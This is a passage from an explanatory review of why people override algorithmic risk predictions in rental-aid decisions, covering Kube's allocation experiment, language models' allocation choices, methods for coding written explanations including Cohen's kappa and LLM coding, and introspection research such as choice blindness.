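The researchers used the third task to sort the people with no goal into types. Each person got two scores from 0 to 10, one for vulnerability-oriented choices and one for outcome-oriented choices, and a score of 7 or more placed them in that type. Of 179 people, 94 were outcome-oriented, 67 were vulnerability-oriented, and 18 were neither. In simulations of people choosing at random, about 40% fit a type, compared with 90% of the real participants.

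Some of that consistency comes from the task. People saw only a few labels on the screen, so they had little to base a choice on except a simple rule about those labels.

### How predictions changed people's choices

Many people's type depended on what they had seen earlier in the survey.

| Seen before the third task | Outcome-oriented | Vulnerability-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 12 | 23 |
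| Labelled examples only | 28 | 12 |
| Predictions in the second task only | 27 | 18 |
| Both | 27 | 14 |

Among people classified into a type, 65% of those who had already seen predictions were outcome-oriented, compared with 34% of those who had not. Kube and colleagues attribute this to goal framing, in which predictions about returns lead people to treat avoiding returns as the purpose of the decision. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so seeing predictions probably caused the difference. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 35 people in the comparison had seen no predictions. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 49 percentage points.

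Kube and colleagues conclude that roughly a third of people always favour vulnerability, a third always favour outcomes, and a third switch to outcomes after seeing predictions. However, no participant did the third task twice, so the researchers never saw anyone switch. The same percentages would arise if predictions moved 40% of people towards outcomes and 9% towards vulnerability. A third is therefore closer to the minimum share of people whose priority depends on whether they see predictions.

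The other main finding concerns the second task. The table shows how many of the ten choices were outcome-oriented, on average, for each type.

| Type in the third task | Facts only | Facts and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-oriented | 4.10 | 6.83 |
| Vulnerability-oriented | 4.42 | 2.67 |

The two types chose almost identically when given only the facts, but moved in opposite directions when given predictions. The overall average rose only from about 4.3 to 5.3, so most of the effect doesn't show in the average.

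A likely reason is that people can't easily tell from a table which household is in more danger. Someone who wants to help the neediest family needs the prediction to identify it. Studying labelled examples was a poor substitute for the prediction. It raised people's average score for predicting risk from 3.7 to just 4.8, and their later choices became more consistent only when the predictions were on the screen.

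### Why a type may not be a settled priority

Kube and colleagues put the third task last so that it couldn't influence the second, but the second could still influence the third. Someone who chose a rule for reading the labels in the second task may have kept using it a few minutes later. The match between the two tasks would then come from people repeating themselves, making it weaker evidence of a settled view about who deserves help.

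The order also complicates the comparison between people who did and didn't see predictions in the second task. Seeing them made some participants outcome-oriented, so each type contains a different mix of people in the two columns. The comparison is cleaner among participants who had studied labelled examples, because about two thirds of them were outcome-oriented with or without predictions. In that group, predictions raised the outcome-oriented people's average from 4.11 to 7.19. The vulnerability-oriented people's average fell only from 3.92 to 3.07, which could easily be chance with 12 and 14 people. The evidence that predictions sharpen people's choices is therefore much stronger for the outcome-oriented.

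The label "outcome-oriented" is also ambiguous. The survey's instructions defined an efficient choice as the one with the biggest benefit, but the scoring treated the outcome-oriented choice as the household with the lowest risk after getting the place. Kube and colleagues acknowledge that three risk levels are too coarse to separate these goals. Some of the 94 may have wanted to help whoever would gain most, and would have switched to the Coles once the place cut their risk to 45%.

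Participants could not express other priorities. Someone who would rather have tossed a coin still had to pick a household, even though *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) lists equal treatment among the standard principles for sharing scarce medical resources. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) points out that earlier research on choosing between kidney patients had the same gap, because it looked only at strict preferences. The participants choosing between households were also overwhelmingly white and male, and their answers did not affect real families.

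The researchers chose the pairs in the second task so that the two priorities conflicted. To see how often such conflicts arise in practice, they also drew households at random from the records. When risk was shown at three levels, the priorities conflicted in only 1.5% of pairs. When it was shown as an exact probability, they conflicted in 33.5% of pairs and in 63.1% of choices among five households. An agency that replaces a coarse rating with a figure like 30% could therefore turn many apparent ties into decisions about values.

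### Language models and the same households

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues asked eight language models about the ten pairs from the second task, presenting every pair to each model ten times in each of four conditions.

Given only the facts, a model usually gave the same answer each time a pair was repeated, but favoured vulnerability in some pairs and outcomes in others. Given only the predictions, every model was highly consistent. Seven were outcome-oriented, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo made the outcome-oriented choice 6% of the time. Given both, nearly all the models moved towards the choices they had made from predictions alone.

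People had shown much the same pattern, which suggests that it comes largely from the materials. Risk is hard to read from the tables and easy to read from the labels, so anything that applies a rule to the labels will look consistent. If the materials do explain the pattern, a person's consistent choices show which rule they used but not how strongly they believe in it.

The human participants split 94 to 67 between the two priorities, so a group of volunteers would probably include people with each. But an agency that used one of these models for every case would apply a single priority throughout, perhaps without having chosen it.

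In the fourth condition, the models predicted the households' risk themselves before choosing. This made little difference to their choices, and Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models lack the framing effect found in people. The comparison isn't quite fair, because every human participant had also begun by guessing risks, including the 35 who counted as unexposed and mostly favoured vulnerability. Seeing a model's predictions seems to have influenced people's choices, and this condition didn't test that.

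Pokharel and colleagues also had two smaller models rank real households from their answers to intake questionnaires, without risk predictions. When they ran the same model twice, the correlation between its two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much stronger models have since replaced all of those in the study, so these results may not hold for current models.

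### Priorities that form during the decision

Kube's experiment can't show whether people already have a priority or form one when they see the choice, but interviews can examine this more closely. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public, asking them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that decides who gets a kidney. Participants first said which facts about a patient should matter. They then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their reasoning aloud.

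Ten participants wanted to favour patients who would gain the most from a transplant, and eight wanted to favour the most urgent cases. These preferences resemble the outcome-oriented and vulnerability-oriented choices, but four people gave both reasons. Participants also considered whether patients had children, whether they had behaved irresponsibly, and whether it was fair to count things patients couldn't control.

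Four of the 20 participants changed their stated views while reasoning. One had dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, but began using it as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six were unsure of their decisions, and some of them wanted more information. Others applied a clear ranking of factors from the start. Keswani and colleagues describe some people as constructing their preferences while they decide. The interviews may have encouraged this, since having to give reasons can make people think of new ones. A sample of 20 is also too small to show how common it is.

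Larger studies have asked people the same questions on different days. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People hardly ever changed their answers on easy pairs, but on controversial ones they departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. In one of the two experiments, people had to confirm each choice and changed fewer than 2% of them, so accidental selections explain little of this inconsistency. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), which followed 404 people over at least three sessions, the figure was 6% to 20%. Some of the less stable participants considered fewer facts about the patients over time, while others seemed to vary at random.

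Instability of this size would not hide a firm priority, because someone who departed from their own rule 15% of the time would still score at least 7 out of 10 in about 95% of tests. But a high score on one occasion doesn't show that the person held that priority before the survey, and Kube's results suggest that for many people it depended on what they had just seen. The Marshes' volunteer may have no view on whether to help the worst-off family or the most promising one until they see the two risks side by side on a screen.

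### Why these overrides are not errors of reliance

In Kube's second task, the vulnerability-oriented participants seem to have believed the predictions and used them to find the household in most danger. They made the outcome-oriented choice 4.4 times out of 10 without predictions and 2.7 times with them. If a researcher had marked that choice as correct, it would look as though the predictions had confused these participants or put them off.

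A person who accepts the prediction but has a different goal is not under-relying on it, but the usual measures of reliance can't distinguish this person from someone who thinks the prediction is wrong.

Such an override can still be a different kind of mistake. If Ben agreed to apply the programme's 25% cut-off, he broke the rule when he refused the Marshes, and the agency could reasonably object. Showing him that the model is accurate won't help, because he already believes it. The agency would have to explain its rule, enforce it or change it. Sometimes the institution's own goals conflict. Kube and colleagues note that US policy is for homelessness services to prioritise people by risk, but the services are often evaluated by how many people return.

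Researchers can separate the two kinds of override by asking for a probability as well as a decision. Ana would answer 15% and Ben 30%. However, people may adjust their estimates to justify what they have already decided. Researchers can also work out each person's priority first and judge their choices against it. By that standard, predictions helped both of Kube's types. Vulnerability-oriented people made choices that matched their type 7.3 times out of ten with predictions and 5.6 times without. For outcome-oriented people, the figures were 6.8 and 4.1. But the predictions may have helped to create the priority used as the standard.

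Mixing the two kinds of override can also mislead an agency that checks outcomes. Suppose volunteers refuse 200 families with a predicted risk of 30%. They refuse 100 because a relative has offered a room, and 15 of those return. They refuse the other 100 because different families have waited longer, and 30 of those return. Overall, 45 of the 200 return. This rate of 22.5% is below the 25% cut-off, so the refusals look sound on average, although half of them went against the programme's rule.

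## How written explanations are collected and coded

Ana's and Ben's refusals look identical in the agency's records, but a sentence of explanation from each would probably show how they differ. To find out how common each kind of override is, researchers have to collect hundreds of such explanations, sort them into categories and count them.

### What to ask, and when

In a hypothetical study, 200 volunteers each judge ten families. For each family, they see a table, a case narrative and a prediction. They decide whether to pay the family's rent and explain their decisions in a text box.

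The wording of the question affects what volunteers write. If the question is "Why did you decide this?", many won't mention the prediction. If it is "Why did you disagree with the prediction?", even someone who barely looked at the prediction will write about it. Asking "What did the model miss?" encourages people to bring up something they think it left out, such as the role of an aunt. Narrow questions make the answers easier to compare, but more of the content then comes from the researcher.

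The researcher also has to choose whether to ask for an explanation after every family or once at the end. Explanations collected after every family can be matched to individual decisions, so the researcher can see what people wrote when they overrode a correct prediction. If asked only at the end, people have to summarise ten decisions from memory. Someone who overrode two predictions for different reasons might mention only one reason, or offer a general opinion about algorithms.

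But asking people to explain every decision can change what they decide. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave 129 university students eight AI suggestions each for improving a piece of their own writing. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory. Students who only chose which suggestions to take accepted 65% of the flawed ones, while students who also had to write a reason for each choice accepted 41%. The second group accepted at least as many of the sound suggestions (86%, compared with 81%). Writing reasons may have made students think harder, but Tao and colleagues can't rule out that the extra time made the difference, or that being asked for reasons hinted that some suggestions were bad.

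Volunteers who explain each decision may rely on a model's predictions about families more carefully than volunteers who don't. A researcher can test this by removing the text box for explanations for a random group and comparing how often each group overrides the model.

People also get tired of writing. The students' most common reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was a vague endorsement such as "it's reasonable", and some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed one. Ten of the 64 students who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions. They typically spent about two minutes on the task, compared with five minutes for the others.

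A reason written before the score appears shows how the volunteer read the family's case, while one written afterwards may also reflect their reaction to the score. The researcher could ask at both points. A volunteer might first write "low income, two hotline calls" and then, after seeing the 30%, "the aunt's room should make it lower", which explains the adjustment. However, volunteers then have to write twice as much.

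Asking for a probability as well as an explanation distinguishes Ana from Ben and helps a researcher interpret a short answer such as "she has her aunt".

### Thinking aloud and interviews

A written explanation leaves out thoughts the writer had and then dropped. To capture more of them, researchers sometimes ask people to think aloud while they decide. For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), 19 members of the public in a small UK city talked through 15 cases of decisions made by algorithms.

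Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used this method to study how people override a prediction. Half of their 26 participants guessed from a table of facts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Everyone practised on five cases with feedback and then judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same 16 again with a model's help while thinking aloud, and a moderator prompted anyone who went quiet. The model was right on ten of the 16 cases.

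Each prediction came with one of two kinds of explanation. One showed how much each fact or word had counted towards the prediction. The other showed the two most similar past cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for both.

Chen and colleagues found three reasons people overrode the AI's prediction. Some already had a strong hunch about the answer. One participant who knew something about truck drivers' pay said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." Others found fault with the explanation, for instance because the model had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct". And some saw signs that the model was unreliable on that kind of case, most clearly when it had been wrong about both of the similar past cases.

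Participants could be wrong to override the model in any of these ways. A few rejected correct predictions because they disagreed with the weight of a single fact. Overriding worked best when the model had been wrong about both similar cases, because it was then seldom right about the current one. People who saw similar cases were right about 71% of the time in both tasks, compared with about 60% on their own and 62.5% for the model. Those who saw the weights were right 61% of the time about income and 64% about professions. With 26 participants, these differences are only suggestive.

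Chen and colleagues expect people who know little about a task to depend on the third route, since the other two require knowledge of the subject. Their five weakest participants improved from 44% alone to 53% with similar cases. But people chosen for a low first score tend to do better the next time regardless, because some of them were unlucky the first time.

The routes may not cover an override like Ana's, because the participants had no source of facts that the model lacked. They could, however, infer more from a biography than a model that only counted words.

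The recordings also show that people's comments do not always match their decisions. In the biography task, people who saw the weights switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one ten times. In four of those cases, they had objected to the explanation before following the prediction. A researcher who counted only objections would have recorded these four cases as resistance.

Interviews let researchers ask follow-up questions, such as what a volunteer meant by "she has her aunt". They are less reliable for finding out what helped someone decide. When Chen and colleagues interviewed participants afterwards, 11 preferred the weights, but seven of them had done better with the similar cases.

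Each session took about 45 minutes, which is why such studies are small. They can also attract unusual people. Chen and colleagues recruited through Twitter and a technology company's message boards, and 42% of their participants considered themselves experts in machine learning. Talking through decisions may also make people more careful than they would be alone. Professionals who decide in teams already explain themselves to each other, so Eiermann and colleagues could use transcripts of real meetings instead. Written explanations are less detailed than any of these records, but a researcher can collect thousands of them and compare randomly assigned groups.

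### Writing a codebook

A code is a label for something a passage expresses, such as "cites missing context". Researchers can take codes from theory or build them from the text.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) sorted transcripts from professionals at a child-welfare agency under three headings from an existing theoretical framework: human discretion, bureaucratic processes and algorithmic decision-making. Using an existing framework makes results easier to compare with other studies, but coders can overlook reasons that the framework doesn't include. Tao and colleagues instead developed their themes from the text. One of them summarised each student's reason in a short note, grouped similar notes and merged groups that overlapped. For example, "outside the project's scope" and "unrelated to the topic" became a single theme. Many researchers combine the two approaches, starting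 with a few codes from theory and adding others as they read.

The codebook gives a definition of each code and the rules for when to use it. Here is a small one for overrides in the Marsh case, with an invented written explanation as an example of each code.

| Code | Use it when the writer… | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | names a fact about this family that the model lacks | "Her aunt has offered them a room and the computer doesn't know that." |
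| General distrust | doubts algorithms whatever the case | "You can't work out people's lives with a formula, so I ignored it." |
| Different goal | thinks something other than risk should decide | "30% sounds right, but other families have waited longer." |

Real answers are often harder to code. "She has family to help her" could be a point about the Marshes' risk or about who deserves the money. "They're more than a number" might be general distrust or a hurried reference to the aunt. The codebook needs a rule for such answers, such as using "missing context" only if the writer names a fact and links it to the family's risk. It also needs a code for answers that remain unclear. Otherwise coders will interpret them differently, and the totals will partly reflect their guesses.

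An explanation can have more than one code if the volunteer gives more than one reason, as in "the formula doesn't know about her aunt, and anyway I don't trust these things."

Two coders usually try out the codebook on a small sample, compare results and rewrite any definitions that caused problems. Then they code the remaining explanations separately. Where they still differ, they discuss the passage until they agree or ask a third person to decide. Chen and colleagues took a shortcut common with long recordings. Two of them coded the same four participants, agreed on a list of codes, and divided the other 22 participants between them, so only one person coded each of those 22.

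Coders should know as little as possible about the result the researchers hope to find. Chen and colleagues coded each decision without knowing whether it was correct. Tao and colleagues worried that a coder who knew about a flaw would take a vague answer as a sign that the student had noticed it. Their main coder therefore first read the students' reasons without the suggestions, then used the suggestions to clear up ambiguous reasons, and finally went back to check that the students' words supported each interpretation.

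### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders read the same 100 explanations and mark whether each one cites missing context.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 30 | 10 |
| **Coder A: no** | 10 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 explanations, but they would agree on some even without reading them. Each coder said "yes" 40 times. If both had answered at random at that rate, they would be expected to both say "yes" to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the explanations and both say "no" to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Chance agreement is therefore 52%.

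Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) uses the conventional threshold of 0.61 for "substantial" agreement, and the kappa here is just below it.

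Kappa is most useful for rare codes. Suppose two coders read 100 explanations. Both find general distrust in one, neither finds it in 95, and each coder alone finds it in two of the other four. They agree 96% of the time, but each finds distrust only three times, so chance agreement is already about 94% and kappa is 0.31. The coders agree on only one of the five explanations in which either finds distrust.

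Two coders can reach a respectable kappa and still disagree widely about the total. In the first example, both coders would report that 40 explanations cite missing context. If coder A had instead said "yes" to all 20 disputed explanations, A would report 50 and B 30, yet kappa would be slightly higher, at 0.60. Researchers should therefore report each coder's total as well as kappa, and calculate both before the coders settle their disputes, because afterwards they agree on everything.

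Some researchers don't want a measure of agreement between coders. Tao and colleagues used reflexive thematic analysis, which treats themes as one researcher's considered interpretation and doesn't take agreement as proof that they are right. One author did most of the coding and the others questioned it. This is a sensible way to discover what kinds of reasons people give, but counts based on it are harder to check. For example, Tao and colleagues found that 14 students who rejected the invented theory explicitly mentioned a factual problem, but another reader might have left out one who was merely "not really sure if it is true".

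### Coding with software

Researchers with thousands of explanations may want software to code them. In the Marsh study, a topic model might group "aunt", "room" and "stay" together, and "waiting", "first" and "fair" together. These groups, called topics, show what people wrote about but not which side they took. A person then has to decide what each topic means. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* found topics in professionals' case notes and grouped them into named themes, such as child custody and legal matters.

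Language models are better at telling the sides apart, and they can also apply a codebook or create their own categories. In *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025) had two OpenAI models apply existing codes to transcripts from physics education. After the researchers adjusted the prompts and settings, agreement with the human coding, measured by kappa, was above 0.6 for three themes and moderate for a fourth.

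Agreement is harder to score when coders build their own categories, because each coder ends up with a different list. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) describes a comparison in which five people and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each sorted 903 survey answers from PhD students. The researchers used the Adjusted Rand Index, which measures how consistently two coders group the same answers together, whatever they call the groups. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The model's agreement with people was 0.61 for detailed codes and 0.54 for broader themes, not far below the 0.68 among people. Agreement varied widely across survey questions.

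All of these scores use human coding as the standard. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) questioned that assumption in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. Three trained people and five language models applied a codebook of 72 codes to messages teachers had sent to an AI assistant. Messages had about two codes on average, so two coders who chose entirely different pairs would still agree that 68 of the 72 codes didn't apply. To avoid counting this as agreement, the researchers divided the number of codes both coders chose by the number at least one of them chose. This ratio averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model.

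An education researcher compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them and showed almost no overall preference between human and model codes, although the models had done worse by the usual reasoning. When the researcher preferred one set in a human-model pair, it was the human's 51.5% of the time. Results varied considerably by model. The researcher preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of comparisons, but preferred the older GPT-4o to them in only 40%.

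The human coders and the models made different mistakes. The models applied some codes too freely, especially codes for an intention that the teacher hadn't stated. When only one side had used the code for teaching support at different levels, the expert approved 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models'. The human coders shared a tendency to use other codes too rarely. For the code for planning a whole lesson, the expert approved 32% of the human uses and 56% of the models'. These results show how two people can agree with each other and both be wrong, although the percentages come from few comparisons and a second expert might have sided with the human coders more often.

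In the Marsh study, a language model would probably do well at finding explanations that mention the aunt. It would be less reliable at judging whether "she has family to help her" is about risk or fairness. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues recommend testing a model on the codebook being used, then deciding for each code whether to use the model.

Answers that give no reason are also a problem for automated coding. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested three earlier language models on German survey answers and found weaknesses with responses such as "don't know", "xxx" or a blank, which human coders had marked as giving no reason. A model that finds reasons in such answers will overstate how many participants gave one.

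A second language model is a poor check on the first. In *Structured AI Demonstrations*, three language models separately coded students' free-text answers. The median kappa (in a version for more than two coders) was 0.88 across the more common codes, but the researchers stress that this does not show whether the coding is valid. In the study of teachers' messages, the models agreed with each other more than with people, so they may well share errors. It is safer to have people code a random sample and examine where they and the model differ.

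### What a count of themes means

In one experiment, people wrote different things about a model depending on how much information they saw, but none of them saw the information they most needed. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) asked 83 online participants to predict whether eight law candidates would pass the bar exam. Everyone saw predictions from the same model, which predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate on the full data, slightly worse than predicting that every candidate would pass.

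One group of 28 people saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and who had built the model. A second group of 27 also saw accuracy statistics. A third group of 28 saw all this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. The extra information was true but didn't help anyone judge whether the model was fair, and Correll and colleagues call such material "trust junk".

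The third group's condition made people rely on the model more. They followed 82.6% of its predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Over-reliance, measured as wrongly following the model, accounted for 89.3% of errors in the third group and 75.3% in the others.

Participants also answered open questions about the model's performance and fairness, and the researchers coded their answers. In the group that saw the least, eight of 28 people (29%) wrote that important information was missing, and 12 of 28 (43%) noticed a problem involving race or gender. Both themes were less common in the groups that saw more.

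The first group had less information, so some of its complaints were accurate. But nobody in any group learned that the model used only race and gender, and only three people, one in each group, partly worked out which facts mattered. The extra charts made people less likely to write that something was missing, but they didn't provide the missing information. An agency that added similar charts to the Marshes' screen might get fewer complaints about missing context and wrongly conclude that its volunteers had everything they needed.

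Correll and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so differences between the groups' answers are better evidence than any single percentage. Each percentage is imprecise. With 28 people, a result of 29% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 47%. The percentages are also closer to a minimum than a full count, since some people may have noticed a gap without writing about it.

Researchers' totals also depend on whether they count people or instances. Correll and colleagues found 19 instances of people describing the model as fair and 15 of unease about whether it could assess a candidate as a whole person. One talkative participant can supply several instances, so these totals don't show how many people held each view. In the imagined study of 200 volunteers, 60 explanations that express distrust of algorithms could come from 60 people who each expressed it once or from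 six people who expressed it every time.

Coding errors can make a rare theme look much more common than it is. Suppose five of every 100 explanations express general distrust, and a language model identifies all five but also mislabels a tenth of the other 95 as distrust. The count will be 14 or 15, almost three times the true number. If these false positives are more common in one group's answers, perhaps because that group wrote more, the comparison between groups will also be wrong.

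The most frequent theme may also explain little about why people override a prediction. Suppose 60 of every 100 volunteers who refuse the Marshes mention the aunt, as do 50 of every 100 who approve the money, often because of the quarrels. The aunt would be the most common theme in the refusals, but mentioning her would barely distinguish the volunteers who overrode the prediction from those who followed it. Even a much larger difference wouldn't prove that the offer of a room changed anyone's mind, because a volunteer can decide first and use the aunt to justify the decision afterwards.

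## Whether written explanations give the real reasons

A volunteer who refuses the Marshes and writes "she can stay with her aunt" seems to be naming a cause. If the aunt's offer was the cause, the volunteer would have been more likely to pay without it. Psychologists have doubted such reports for half a century because something can change people's decisions without their realising it. When asked for a reason, people often work out a plausible one instead of remembering the real one, and the invented reason can look just like a true one.

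### Influences that people miss

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

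The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, so they had to say something else, and some may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. Another of the experiments is less open to these objections. Eighty-one students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising a related pair made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such questions, it raised the share who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall most of the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead, for example, that their mothers used Tide.

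When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these reports did not match the real effects. For some answers, no students reported an influence, and for others, more than twice as many reported one as the pairs could have influenced.

The Marshes' volunteer could miss similar influences, such as whether the aunt's offer comes before or after the quarrels in the narrative, or whether the previous family was in much worse trouble.

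### Reasons that anyone could have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own decisions from ideas about what usually causes such decisions. If so, a stranger with the same ideas should give the same explanations.

Nisbett and a colleague tested this with a long file about a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. They randomly included or left out five facts, including that she was attractive, that she had an excellent academic record, and that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had never seen the file guessed how such facts would affect such ratings. The table shows how closely the participants' reports correlated with the facts' actual effects and with the observers' guesses, where 1 is a perfect match.

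| Rating | Reports and actual effects | Reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, and observers were just as accurate about it (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report doesn't show insight into one's own mind unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

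Each of these correlations is based on only five facts, so the low ones are very imprecise. Critics have also reanalysed the data with different statistical tests and found evidence that participants had some insight into their ratings.

The theory predicts that people will report a real cause correctly if it is both noticeable and plausible, as the aunt's offer is. A volunteer persuaded by the offer would therefore probably mention it. But a volunteer influenced by a family's race, as seems to have happened in Green and Chen's experiment, probably wouldn't mention race and might cite the aunt instead.

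### Defending a choice they didn't make

The clearest evidence that invented reasons can pass for real ones comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people seem not to notice that someone has switched what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive woman in each pair. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

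Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they mentioned later. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between those explanations and the others. Some participants praised a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the woman they had chosen, such as by praising her smile when the substituted face was solemn, so some explanations still reflected the original choice.

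People may notice far more swaps than they mention. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. The total rose to 92% when the researchers revealed the trick afterwards and asked which pictures had been swapped. Participants' pupils also widened after swaps they didn't object to, a sign of surprise. In a second experiment, with black-and-white faces more like the original ones, the total was 72%. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, which tested the kind of judgement an eyewitness makes, people noticed 19% of swaps immediately and 61% at some point.

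These results weaken the claim that people don't know what they chose, but they still give reason to doubt written explanations. Of the ten participants in Grassi and colleagues' study who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. They apparently knew it was the wrong picture and defended it anyway, because the task seemed to call for that. A volunteer who has to fill in a text box before moving on to the next family may do something similar.

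This evidence shows that researchers can't use detail or confidence to identify which of people's reasons for their real choices are true, but it doesn't show that those reasons are usually false.

### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that many of the studies behind this doubt had asked questions that participants couldn't answer from memory. They argue that people can report what they are attending to, and often can shortly afterwards. But people can't report a step they never attended to, such as how they recognised a face, or one that practice has made automatic. When asked about such a step, they have to infer an answer.

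As evidence, they cite an experiment in which people said where they would put a card and then placed it. The stated and actual placements matched in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. They also reinterpret a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson had used. Participants had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. When they got stuck, the experimenter casually set one cord swinging, and many soon solved the problem by making a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, but everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps did. Those who didn't mention it had experienced the solution as a single flash, so the hint may never have had their full attention.

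Sorting cards by a simple rule is much easier to describe than weighing an aunt's offer against old quarrels. The reply still helps to separate questions that people can answer from memory from those they can't. For the Marshes' volunteer, it suggests roughly this order, from the most reliable answers to the least:

| Question | What the answer draws on |
|---|---|
| "Say whatever you're thinking" (while reading) | Current thoughts |
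| "What did you notice about this family?" (just after deciding) | Recent memory |
| "Why did you refuse?" (just after deciding) | Recent memory and a theory about what mattered |
| "How did you use the predictions?" (after ten families) | Older memories, combined into a general account |
| "Would you have paid if there had been no aunt?" | A guess about something that never happened |

Most written explanations of overrides answer "Why did you refuse?", so they mix memory with inference. A volunteer who writes "her aunt has a room, so I refused" probably remembers noticing the room. The "so" is less certain because it implies an answer to the last question in the table, which is about a decision the volunteer never faced and therefore can't remember.

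Written explanations are less reliable if the narrative is still on the screen, because the volunteer can search it for a reason that played no part in the decision. A researcher could prevent this by hiding the narrative before the text box appears. People may also leave more out when they write than when they speak. Ericsson and Simon cite a creativity test in which written answers showed more self-censorship than spoken ones.

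They also quote an earlier psychologist's view that a record of someone's thinking is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". So if a volunteer doesn't mention the 30%, that is only weak evidence that they ignored it.

### How asking for reasons changes decisions

Having to explain a decision can also change it, so an accurate explanation may describe a decision the volunteer would not otherwise have made. Ericsson and Simon found that simply thinking aloud generally doesn't change how people solve a problem, though it can slow them down when they have to put something visual into words. In one experiment with pictures of letters, people who thought aloud took about 50% longer but solved as many problems.

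Asking people for reasons has a larger effect. In a 1962 study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, some participants had to give a reason for every move. They solved the puzzles in fewer moves than the others and later did better on a harder one. A follow-up found the same advantage when people gave their reasons silently, and they took no longer than a group that gave no reasons. In a third study, the researchers asked for reasons only once, at the start, and it made no difference on the first puzzle. The effect may appear only if people keep giving reasons.

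The nearest evidence on AI advice is Tao and colleagues' writing experiment, in which students who had to justify each choice were better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, concludes that requiring extra effort can change how much people rely on advice without helping them tell when it is right. It describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated numbers with AI advice. The researchers tried adding a permanent disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and giving advice that only implied its answer.

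The students only had to write their reasons down. Being accountable to a supervisor who might challenge a decision could have a different effect. A limited search found no experiment that tested this kind of accountability with algorithmic advice, so its effect on overrides is uncertain. It might make volunteers read more carefully or push them towards whatever is easiest to defend. Some would then follow the prediction, because they are unlikely to be blamed for using the official number. Others would rely on a fact they can name, such as the aunt's offer, even if a vaguer worry about the family was better founded.

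### Removing one detail

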